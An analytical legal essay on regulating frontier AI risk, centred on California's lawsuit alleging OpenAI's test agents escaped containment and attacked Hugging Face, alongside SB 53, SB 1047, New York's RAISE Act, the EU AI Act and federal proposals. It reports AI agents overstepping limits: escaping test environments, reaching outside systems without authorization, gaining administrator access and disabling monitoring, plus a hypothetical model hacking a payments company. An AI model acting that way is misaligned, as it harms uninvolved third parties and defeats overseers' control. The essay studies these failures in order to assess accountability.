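| Allegation | Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, with their usual protections removed | Adequacy | The design of the environment and what staff knew about its weaknesses |
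| OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped | Adequacy if staff missed them, adherence if policy required them to act | Alerts, logs and staff messages from before the attack |
| OpenAI broke its own internal policies | Adherence | A comparison of the policies with records of the tests |
| OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight | Honesty | A comparison of its statements with its practice |
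| OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control but had disclosed only 27 | Honesty | The full list of incidents and the reasons for leaving some out |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face and other outside systems | Harm | The victims' records |

SB 53 legally requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but the Unfair Competition Law does not require companies to follow their internal policies, so breaking one is not illegal in itself. A breach is still useful evidence, because the policy shows what precautions OpenAI thought necessary. It can also make a public statement false. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports the allegation that OpenAI never implemented the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had published that framework, so if the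 allegation is true, anyone who relied on it was misinformed.

The honesty allegations may be the easiest to prove, just as the ban on misrepresentation was the most useful part of Facebook's 2012 order. Much depends on OpenAI's exact words. OpenAI could argue that it kept a promise to use "robust" monitoring, but a claim of constant oversight is hard to reconcile with learning about a two-day attack from the victim.

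The figure of 80 came from OpenAI, so it is more reliable than an estimate by the state's lawyers. But it counts every loss of control during testing, and an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website is much less serious than an attack by 700 agents. The figure also doesn't show how often control failed, because that depends on how many tests OpenAI ran. The gap between 80 and 27 is suspicious, but it would be less so if the undisclosed incidents were trivial or OpenAI had only just found them.

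The attack on Hugging Face is well documented, though the measurable damage was modest. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards allowed autonomous AI agents*, published a ChatGPT-written analysis of the complaint; ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product. According to that analysis, Hugging Face had to assign its whole security team to repairs for two weeks. This was a real harm to a company that had done nothing wrong, but far smaller than the catastrophes that legislators wrote SB 53 to address. The state also alleges intrusions into code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information, and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

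### OpenAI's response and what the state wants

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened, and pointed to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

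OpenAI's complaint that it has been singled out has some truth, but it is a better reason to sue its competitors too than to drop the case against OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar groups told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A common practice can still be careless. In a 1932 case, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, although few tugboat companies supplied them.

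The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI cooperated. Bonta served a subpoena on September 30, and the state alleges that it received only "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted messages. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. OpenAI did give the state the figure of more than 80, the most damaging number in the complaint, but apparently not the details needed to interpret it.

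California is asking the court to order the defendants to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them, and each pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000. Misleading statements could cost OpenAI far more, because courts can count violations by the number of messages a company sends. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties counted this way against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

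The court order would matter more than the money, but it is also the least developed part of the state's case. Vinyas calls the requested order "somewhat underspecified" and notes that other states have asked for more specific measures against OpenAI, such as a halt to new models until outsiders verify the safeguards. The LabMD ruling does not bind a California court, but an order that only required adequate safeguards would have the same weakness as the order in that case. An order to keep certain tests physically disconnected from the internet would be much easier to enforce.

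As of December 5, there is no known ruling, and no known formal answer from OpenAI. In a comment on Vinyas's post, Garrett Baker doubted the case would move fast enough to matter unless the state sought a preliminary injunction, a temporary order a court can issue before trial.

### Why the case needed an attack

In a statement quoted by Headwaters Wire, Bonta summed up the law as "Don’t do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place". That is a process standard, since OpenAI's testing would have violated it even if no agent had escaped. But the state sued only after an attack.

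Part of the reason is that outsiders could not see the procedures. OpenAI's test environment was inside the company, no state inspector had a right to visit it, and SB 53 did not require a report. Hugging Face investigated because it had been attacked, doing the kind of checking that TD Bank's regulators and Facebook's assessors should have done earlier in their own cases. Its investigation led to OpenAI's public account in July, a state investigation announced in September and eventually the admission about the 80 incidents.

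Officials are also more willing to act when harm has occurred. The Midas Project's February allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex involved no injury and led to no reported enforcement, but the July attack led to a lawsuit within four months.

The attack shows that OpenAI's safeguards failed, but even good safeguards can fail, so the attack by itself won't prove in court that the company acted unfairly or deceptively. To show that OpenAI acted unfairly, the state needs evidence about the test environment, the monitoring and what staff did with the warnings. To show deception, it needs the company's statements and the records that contradict them. Nearly everything in the table above, apart from its last row, concerns what OpenAI did before the attack or what it told people about it.

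The order of events creates a risk for OpenAI. The judge will examine those procedures knowing exactly where they failed.

### Was the attack "entirely foreseeable"?

California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. But people who know that something happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

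In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski tested how knowing the outcome affects legal judgments. One group took part in an imaginary hearing before any flood and decided whether a city should pay for a drawbridge operator to protect a riverside property from flooding. A second group received matching evidence as jurors in an imaginary trial. They learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and they decided whether the city had been negligent. Both groups had to apply the rule that the precaution was necessary if the probability of a flood was above 10%.

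In the first group, 24% thought the city should take the precaution. In the second, 57% found the city negligent for not taking it. Both groups had equivalent evidence about the risk, so knowing about the flood more than doubled the share of people who thought the precaution necessary. A third group also learned of the flood, but its instructions warned about hindsight and asked jurors to imagine how events might have turned out differently. The third group's verdicts did not differ significantly from the second's.

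Compliance law relies on decision-makers to set the outcome aside, and the failure of that warning suggests that telling them to do so does little good. The experiment may apply less to California's case, because it used imaginary facts and a judge will probably decide the claims without a jury. But legal experience may not be much protection. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) found hindsight bias among federal magistrate judges too.

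California can reasonably reply that its case differs from the experiment. It alleges that OpenAI had signs of trouble before the attack, whereas nobody in the experiment's imaginary city had already reported water coming over the bank. A warning written at the time, like those in TD Bank's files, lets a judge see what the company knew without inferring it from the result.

Some of OpenAI's warnings are more useful as evidence than others. The state points out that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. This proves that OpenAI knew of the general danger, but it is weak evidence of how likely these agents were to escape from this environment in July. OpenAI's admission in February about its monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex is more useful. Although it concerned staff use of a different model, it shows that the company knew the limits of after-the-fact monitoring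 five months before the attack.

The state's best evidence would be the signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. According to the analysis Hetzscholdt published, the state alleges that researchers had already observed agents using the internet without authorization. If so, OpenAI knew its agents could escape because it had already seen it happen.

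Boone reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring, and a research report published a month later on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. Both came too late to show what OpenAI knew in July, so they don't establish foreseeability. They do support the claim that the danger continues, which matters for a court order.

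The California Attorney General alleges in the complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the early signs, and how much hindsight matters may depend on which it did. If employees read an alert about escaped agents and carried on, the judge can rely on how those employees reacted at the time. If the signs sat unread among thousands of other log entries, someone picked them out after learning which ones mattered. OpenAI might still be at fault for not looking, but the state would then have to show that a reasonable developer would have noticed the signs, and hindsight distorts that kind of judgment.

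California may be claiming more than it needs to by calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI could respond by showing that nobody foresaw it. Under a cost-benefit test like the FTC's, stricter isolation could have been necessary even if an escape was unlikely, so the state could make that argument while admitting that an attack on Hugging Face was improbable.

Knowing when OpenAI discovered the 80 losses of control would help settle the matter. If staff had recorded dozens of them before July, the company had ample warning that its environment did not reliably contain its agents. But if OpenAI found most of them by searching old logs after the attack, the number is better evidence that its monitoring was poor than that it foresaw the attack.

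## Laws that ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable

SB 53 was of little use to California after the July attack. A large developer that follows its own framework and describes it honestly has met the act's main duties, no matter how much risk it takes. Legislators in several places have written measures that go further. Some would let an official or a judge decide that the risk remaining after a developer's safeguards is too high, and one might make the developer pay for any harm its models cause.

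Larkfield, the fictional developer, can test all of these laws. Suppose it now earns $5 billion a year, spent $200 million on the computing power to train its latest model, and follows its full safety policy exactly. A customer asks the model to sort out some unpaid invoices. Working without supervision, the model breaks into a payments company's network and corrupts its records. Nobody is hurt, but the payments company loses $1 billion. Larkfield has probably not broken SB 53. The loss even falls just short of the act's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than $1 billion in losses.

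### Reasonable care in SB 1047

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included at least $500 million in damage from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it prohibited them from releasing a model that posed such a risk.

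The bill listed four considerations for judging reasonable care: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None was conclusive. Larkfield's perfect adherence to its protocol would have counted in its favor, but a judge could still have found the protocol too weak.

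The bill therefore would have left the courts to decide, case by case, how much risk was acceptable. An independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year from 2026, and the Attorney General would have enforced the bill.

A developer could have violated SB 1047 without hurting anyone, but the state could have collected the main penalty only if the violation caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation. Without such harm or threat, the Attorney General's main remedy would have been a court order.

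Anthropic had pressed for a change of this kind in a July 2024 letter. It urged legislators to drop most enforcement before any harm occurred and focus on holding developers responsible for actual catastrophes, arguing that the science of AI safety was too new for the state to prescribe precautions. The drawback is that a reckless developer would have escaped the main penalty if it happened not to cause a catastrophe.

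Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted a law based on empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing.

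Senator Wiener replied that the veto left companies that are building an extremely powerful technology under no binding restrictions, and that voluntary commitments were unenforceable and rarely worked out well for the public. He complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

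In his veto message, Newsom objected more to which models the bill covered than to the duty of reasonable care. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and drops the duty. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. That lobbying may explain the change better than the veto message does.

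### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, in the first version of the RAISE Act. That version barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the National Law Review, critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. Larkfield's accident would just meet that threshold. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the maximum penalties as $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones.

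Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The signed text still required developers to put in place safeguards against unreasonable risk before deploying a model. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes DLA Piper lawyer Michael Atleson, who called such duties "fundamentally different" from a requirement to describe risks. The amendments removed these duties. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law no longer contains the ban on deployment or the requirement for annual independent audits.

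New York thus repealed its limit on risk before it applied to anyone. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act closely resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments. Every three months or so, they must also send a new state office a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the attorney general enforces the act and that private parties cannot sue under it. The new office can write rules, so New York may be able to tighten some of these duties without another vote, though the power to make rules about reports falls far short of the power to set a limit on risk.

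Illinois has since passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The report defends mandatory transparency by arguing that AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules, much as the Carnegie report on SB 53 does.

That is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but New York's original ban did not prescribe any. A court could have applied the words "unreasonable risk" to a model built ten years later. The better objection is the one Judge Tjoflat made to the FTC's order in LabMD, that a company cannot tell from such words what it has to do.

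### Acceptable risk under the EU's AI Act

A European Union law now in force requires AI developers to do more than follow their own safety policies. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks to such things as public health and safety. A developer whose policy required nothing could therefore follow that policy fully and still violate Article 55.

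The act does not specify how much risk may remain. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives some of the missing detail. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the act. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed.

Under the code, each signatory writes its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. These are normally measurable tiers of model ability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory must justify its criteria and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The code singles out the same four risks that OpenAI covers in its Frontier Governance Framework, so the tiers that the Midas Project could not find in OpenAI's system cards probably come from the code.

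The developer also sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In it, the developer explains in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable and names the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Naming the conditions makes the developer's judgment easier to check later. If Larkfield had written that its case depended on the model being unable to break into a commercial network, one successful break-in would refute it.

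Larkfield would still choose its own level of acceptable risk, as it does under SB 53, but officials could reject its reasoning. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if nobody was harmed, but only if it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. How much risk the AI Office will tolerate is still unknown, because its first inquiries are only a few months old.

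### The planned investigations and the research exemption

Those inquiries concern OpenAI and Anthropic. While OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face in tests, one of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to a Euronews report recounted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and then sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the office's first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

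The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a strong defense. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers think the act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. But Stanciuc reports that, according to people familiar with the Commission's plans, they could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

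The text of the act partly supports each side. Article 55 refers to risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and the word "development" would add little if nothing that happens before release counted. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. But the act defines such testing as a trial that a company runs outside the laboratory to gather data, and an escape does not fit that definition well.

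Much may depend on what the companies did with the models afterwards. If a company later sold a model that had escaped, or a closely related one, the Commission can argue that the company's risk assessment for that product should have covered the escape. If the company never released the model, the lawyers' reading looks stronger. OpenAI could also argue that the July attack came before the Commission had the power to impose fines.

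The code requires developers to decide whether a risk is acceptable before they continue developing a model. But if the exemption is read broadly, the Commission could do little about a developer that lost control of a model in its own laboratory.

### The SAFE AI Act and liability without fault

Some legislators in Washington want to stop developers from deciding what level of risk is acceptable. Advocacy groups including ARI (2026) urged Senate leaders in September to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. Senators were then discussing a looser duty of care. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposal to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would have to produce evidence that they had been careful, whereas in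 LabMD the FTC had to prove that the company had not been.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, follows the advocates' approach. Jacobs complained that "the companies write their own rules" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, without waiting for harm.

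That would deal with a weakness of the assessments at Facebook, where the company chose which controls the assessor tested. The government would also have to hire people who can test frontier models, and write standards in a field where even OpenAI lacked a robust test for long-range autonomy. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, though the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

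Other federal proposals would rely on private reviewers. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes an earlier draft under which licensed auditors would have reviewed both whether a company followed its own framework and whether its measures against risk were adequate. Homewood and colleagues treat these as separate reviews. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers, but would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.

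The SAFE AI Act differs most from the state laws in what happens after an accident. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as Larkfield's payments company. OpenAI says it never told its agents to attack anyone, but that would not be a defense under the Act.

This may or may not amount to strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The traditional example is a tiger's owner, who must pay if the tiger escapes and mauls a neighbor, however strong the cage was. The word "unintended" in Hashim and colleagues' summary does not settle whether the draft goes that far, because the law can still require proof of carelessness when harm is unintended, as it does in most places when a driver accidentally hits a pedestrian.

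The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) supports the tiger rule, arguing that it would shift risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues from AI. Reed and colleagues describe a legal difficulty that also favors the rule. Responsibility for the acts of an agent or the failure of a machine normally depends on whether someone could have foreseen the problem and taken precautions. An autonomous AI system chooses its own means of reaching a goal, so its owner may truthfully say that nobody could have predicted what it did. A rule based on fault could then leave the victim without compensation.

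Reed and colleagues also supply an argument against putting all the liability on developers. A developer knows its model's limitations but not how customers will use it, while a business that adapts the model knows how it will be used but may know little about its limitations. If either one is liable for everything, it has to pay for things outside its knowledge and control. If Larkfield's customer had switched off a safeguard and given the model passwords it did not need, Larkfield could fairly object to paying the whole billion. A legislature could address this objection by letting the developer recover part of the money from the customer.

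Strict liability is the purest outcome standard among these measures. The developer, rather than an official, decides how much risk is acceptable and pays for any harm that results. A court decides only whether the model caused the loss and how large it was, so hindsight about the developer's precautions no longer matters. But the developer becomes liable only after someone has been harmed.

Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that another liability proposal in Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would help third parties sue AI developers. In Europe, a revised directive extends liability without fault to defective software sold after December 9, 2026. The directive would not help the payments company because only individuals can claim under it. They still have to show that the product was defective.

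### What Larkfield would owe

The table applies each measure to the $1 billion accident, assuming that Larkfield followed its policy, told the truth about it and had no earlier violations.

| Measure | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Is Larkfield liable? | The most it could owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | Larkfield | Probably not | Nothing |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A court | If it took too little care or released a model with an unreasonable risk | $20 million, plus any damages the state won |
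| RAISE Act as first passed | A court | If deploying the model created an unreasonable risk | $10 million |
| EU AI Act | Larkfield, subject to the Commission's review | If it was at least negligent in assessing or reducing the risk | $150 million |
| SAFE AI Act, if liability requires fault | The government | If it was careless | $1 billion, plus civil penalties for any violation |
| SAFE AI Act, if liability is strict | The government | Yes | $1 billion, plus civil penalties for any violation |

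The $20 million is 10% of the cost of Larkfield's computing power, and the $150 million is 3% of its revenue. Larkfield would owe little under current state laws, even if it had violated them. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes these laws as capping a developer's total liability for incidents at between $1 million and $3 million, though California's limit actually applies to each violation. Even $3 million is only 0.3% of the payments company's loss, and the state would keep the money.

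Under the measures that require fault, the size of the loss does not show whether Larkfield was to blame. Suppose the accident caused a $1 billion loss and a $5 million safeguard would have prevented it. Under a cost-benefit test like the FTC's, Larkfield should have bought the safeguard if the chance of the accident was one in 100 (an expected loss of $10 million), but not if it was one in 10,000 (an expected loss of $100,000).

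The accident is evidence that the chance was one in 100 rather than one in 10,000, because it was a hundred times as likely to happen at the higher figure. This helps a prosecutor who has to prove that the model posed an unreasonable risk, as under New York's original ban. It helps less in proving that Larkfield took too little care, since a careful developer might have run every sensible test before release and still estimated the chance at one in 10,000.

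Under the SAFE AI Act, Larkfield might also argue that government evaluators had tested the model and allowed its release. Legislators would have to decide whether that is a defense. If it is, the payments company bears the loss whenever the evaluators miss something. If it isn't, Larkfield has a reason to keep looking for dangers after the evaluators have finished.

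## What judging by procedure rewards and what it hides

The cases so far differ mainly in who wrote the standard and who noticed the problem. The entries on OpenAI rest on allegations that no court has ruled on.

| Case | Duty | Who wrote the standard | Did the law require harm? | Main evidence of a breach | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment advisers | Have procedures that fit the business, and follow them | Congress and the SEC, though each firm wrote its own procedures | No | Gaps in the procedures, and steps the firm skipped | SEC staff |
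| TD Bank | Run an adequate anti-money-laundering program | Congress and bank regulators | Not for the program offense | Unmonitored transactions and years of internal warnings | Regulators and the bank's auditors |
| LabMD | Keep patients' data reasonably secure | The FTC, case by case | Yes, actual or likely | Weak security and an exposed file | A security company, then the FTC |
| Facebook | Run a privacy program and not mislead users | The FTC, though Facebook chose the controls | No | Misleading statements | An assessor Facebook hired, then the FTC |
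| Volkswagen | Meet an emissions limit without rigging the cars | Congress and regulators | No | Road tests | University engineers, then regulators |
| Waymo | Drive safely on freeways | California | No | Cars that entered a closed stretch | California |
| xAI | Keep a model's dishonesty rate below 50% | xAI | No | The company's own published score | xAI, then outside critics |
| OpenAI's model releases | Follow its own safety framework | OpenAI | No | OpenAI's published documents | The Midas Project |
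| Anthropic | Follow its own safety policy | Anthropic | No | Anthropic's own list of lapses | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's escaped agents | Avoid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices | The California legislature | No | The attack, internal records and public statements | Hugging Face, then California |

Only the FTC had to connect a company's conduct to harm, but many of the investigations started because harm had occurred or an outsider happened to find the problem. The people whose job was to check seldom found the breach first, though SEC examiners did find Two Point's borrowed handbook. Companies with a duty to keep an AI safety policy had written the policy themselves.

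### Early repairs, good records and easy counting

The best argument for judging procedure is that officials can act before anyone gets hurt. If they find that a developer has skipped a test, the developer can still run it before there is a catastrophe that nobody can undo.

Krawiec (2003) recounts in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that the US Sentencing Commission considered an early proposal to sentence companies by outcome, with fines tied to the harm done and adjusted for the chance of detection. If a crime cost the public $1 million and investigators caught one such crime in four, the fine would be $4 million. The commission found this unworkable because it could not put a figure on every kind of harm and had no reliable data on how often companies got caught. Instead, it gave companies credit for having compliance programs, as business groups had lobbied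 it to do. The harm and the chance of detection would be even harder to estimate for an AI catastrophe.

Judging by procedure also rewards companies for keeping records, which is mostly good. TD Bank's files showed what its managers had known and when. But a company can produce a record without doing the work. Some people in the offshore oil industry use the term "pencil-whipping" for extensive safety paperwork that may have little to do with what happens on the platform, according to *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a National Academies report on how governments regulate pipelines and offshore drilling.

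Officials who check procedures also tend to check whatever is easiest to count. Everyday injuries among offshore drilling crews are easy to count, for example, but an operator can reduce them with little effect on the risk of an explosion or a capsizing. Banks that file needless suspicious activity reports are responding to the same kind of counting.

### What a clean record can conceal

A perfect record of following a policy can conceal a gap in the policy itself, like the one at TD Bank. It can also conceal luck, which is harder to spot. When a company follows its policy and nothing bad happens, it is natural to credit the policy even if the danger was small to begin with, as METR thought was largely the case with Anthropic's models. Some 300 metal finishing firms joined a voluntary program that the EPA launched with their industry in 1998, and they could show that they polluted less than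 in 1992. But a study that Coglianese and Nash describe in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* found that many of the improvements came before the program existed. The program had some effect, mainly by spreading information, but much less than the comparison with 1992 suggested.

A clean record also covers only the risks that fall within the policy. The National Academies cite research on small companies that had to write risk plans if they kept more than a certain amount of a hazardous chemical. Some avoided this duty by moving chemicals off-site to stay under the limit, but part of the stock ended up in unsafe storage, which increased the danger.

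AI developers can miss risks even in good faith, because a list of known dangers leaves out whatever its writers did not think of. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, and most got close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

Scope can also depend on what counts as a new model. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher describes a February 2026 update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The updated version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led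 Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model. Google may well have done every test it should have, but an outsider could not tell, and the answer depended on whether Google considered the model new.

### Courts that accept the form of compliance

Researchers have studied paper compliance most closely in US employment law. An employer can often escape liability for a supervisor's harassment if it did not know about it, took reasonable care to prevent and correct it, and had a complaint procedure that the employee unreasonably failed to use.

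A company can use a procedure to shield itself from liability. Krawiec cites a 2000 case in which an employee of the supermarket chain Publix had complained informally to three managers. A federal appeals court held that these complaints did not count as telling the company, because its harassment policy named other channels. She also quotes lawyers who advised employers to make their diversity training "jury worthy" and to keep prejudices and stereotypes out of the discussion, because courts had admitted remarks from such sessions as evidence of discrimination. Training that follows this advice protects the company at trial, but it probably does less to change how employees treat one another.

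Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested whether judges generally accept such structures at face value by analyzing a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to infer from the mere presence of a policy or grievance procedure that an employer had not discriminated. In the process they call legal endogeneity, employers adopt a structure to show that they obey a vague law, other employers copy it, and judges eventually treat it as what the law requires, so employers help define their own duty.

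Judges deferred most when the plaintiff had little clout and when the legal theory required them to rule on something about the organization that they could not observe. The second condition should worry anyone who wants courts to judge AI safety policies, because a judge who reads a developer's framework still cannot see whether its safety team has any influence.

In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on these structures uncritically. They used the same opinions as the earlier article, so their finding does not independently confirm it. It is also unclear whether this reliance caused the rulings, since a judge who already favors the employer may cite its policy as a convenient reason.

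The opinions show how judges reasoned, but not how often the employer had in fact discriminated. If grievance procedures do reduce discrimination, a judge who gives them some weight is making a reasonable inference. The sample also leaves out cases that settled before a judge wrote an opinion, and it ends in 1999. Not all courts defer, either. Krawiec reports that between 1994 and 2001, only two organizations received a lighter federal sentence for having an effective compliance program.

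### Do compliance programs reduce misconduct?

Deference would matter less if the programs worked, but Krawiec argues that the evidence doesn't show that they do, and that a company can easily imitate the outward signs of a good program. If she is right, the law is too lenient with companies that misbehave behind a convincing program, and it pushes honest companies to buy expensive programs they don't need.

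She could find only three large studies of programs like those in the federal sentencing guidelines, and none showed that the programs deterred crime. One compared the conduct codes of 485 corporations with actions that four federal agencies took against them from 1973 to 1980, and found little relationship. In another, on workplace safety law, companies with more of the recommended features had more willful and repeated violations, the kinds most likely to involve managers. The researchers speculated that some companies were using their programs to hide what managers knew or to reduce the penalty.

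Krawiec also reviewed research on ethics codes alone. In one study, the researcher concluded from interviews with 57 employees of four large Canadian companies that codes changed behavior only "on very rare occasions".

Krawiec's evidence is good enough to show that courts should not assume a compliance program works, but it is too weak to show that programs in general fail. The data on the 485 corporations predate the sentencing guidelines by more than a decade. The safety study found only a correlation, which may arise because companies that inspectors have already caught have the strongest reason to build a program. Krawiec acknowledges that much of the research on ethics codes, on both sides, relies on self-reports. She does not claim that compliance programs are inherently bad, and she cites evidence that the commitment of top managers does affect misconduct.

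The idea that companies comply only for show may also be too simple. Silbey and a coauthor, who observed safety practices at several sites, found that people inside organizations saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending partly on their expertise and authority. A safety engineer could find a procedure useful even if a manager in the same organization found it a nuisance. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) discusses Edelman's later book and the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. Pollution law provides part of an answer.

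### Planning laws that cut toxic pollution

In the 1990s, fourteen states adopted planning requirements for factories that used toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used the differences between states as a natural experiment. She tracked just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes over time at plants that had to plan with changes at plants that did not. Comparing changes accounts for the possibility that the regulated plants were cleaner from the start.

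Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by more than similar plants elsewhere, and they were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, describing an earlier version of the study, put the difference in releases at nearly 60,000 pounds. For scale, the average plant in a later study released about 252,000 pounds a year.

That later study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui 2011), covered 7,157 plants from 1988 to 2003. Releases fell by about 12% after a state adopted a pollution prevention program. The drop was 24% in states that acted early and only 5% in those that acted late, perhaps because plants in the late states had already learned from the others. But Bui tested a broader group of programs, including grants, awards and filing fees. Free technical advice and education worked best, which suggests that these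 programs succeeded partly by helping companies rather than by giving them duties.

Both studies depend on figures the plants reported themselves. Bui found that penalties for failing to report lowered reported releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Filing fees were associated with higher reported releases, which may reflect more honest reporting rather than more pollution. Bennear's result could contain similar errors, though it is hard to see why plants in fourteen states would have invented their improvements.

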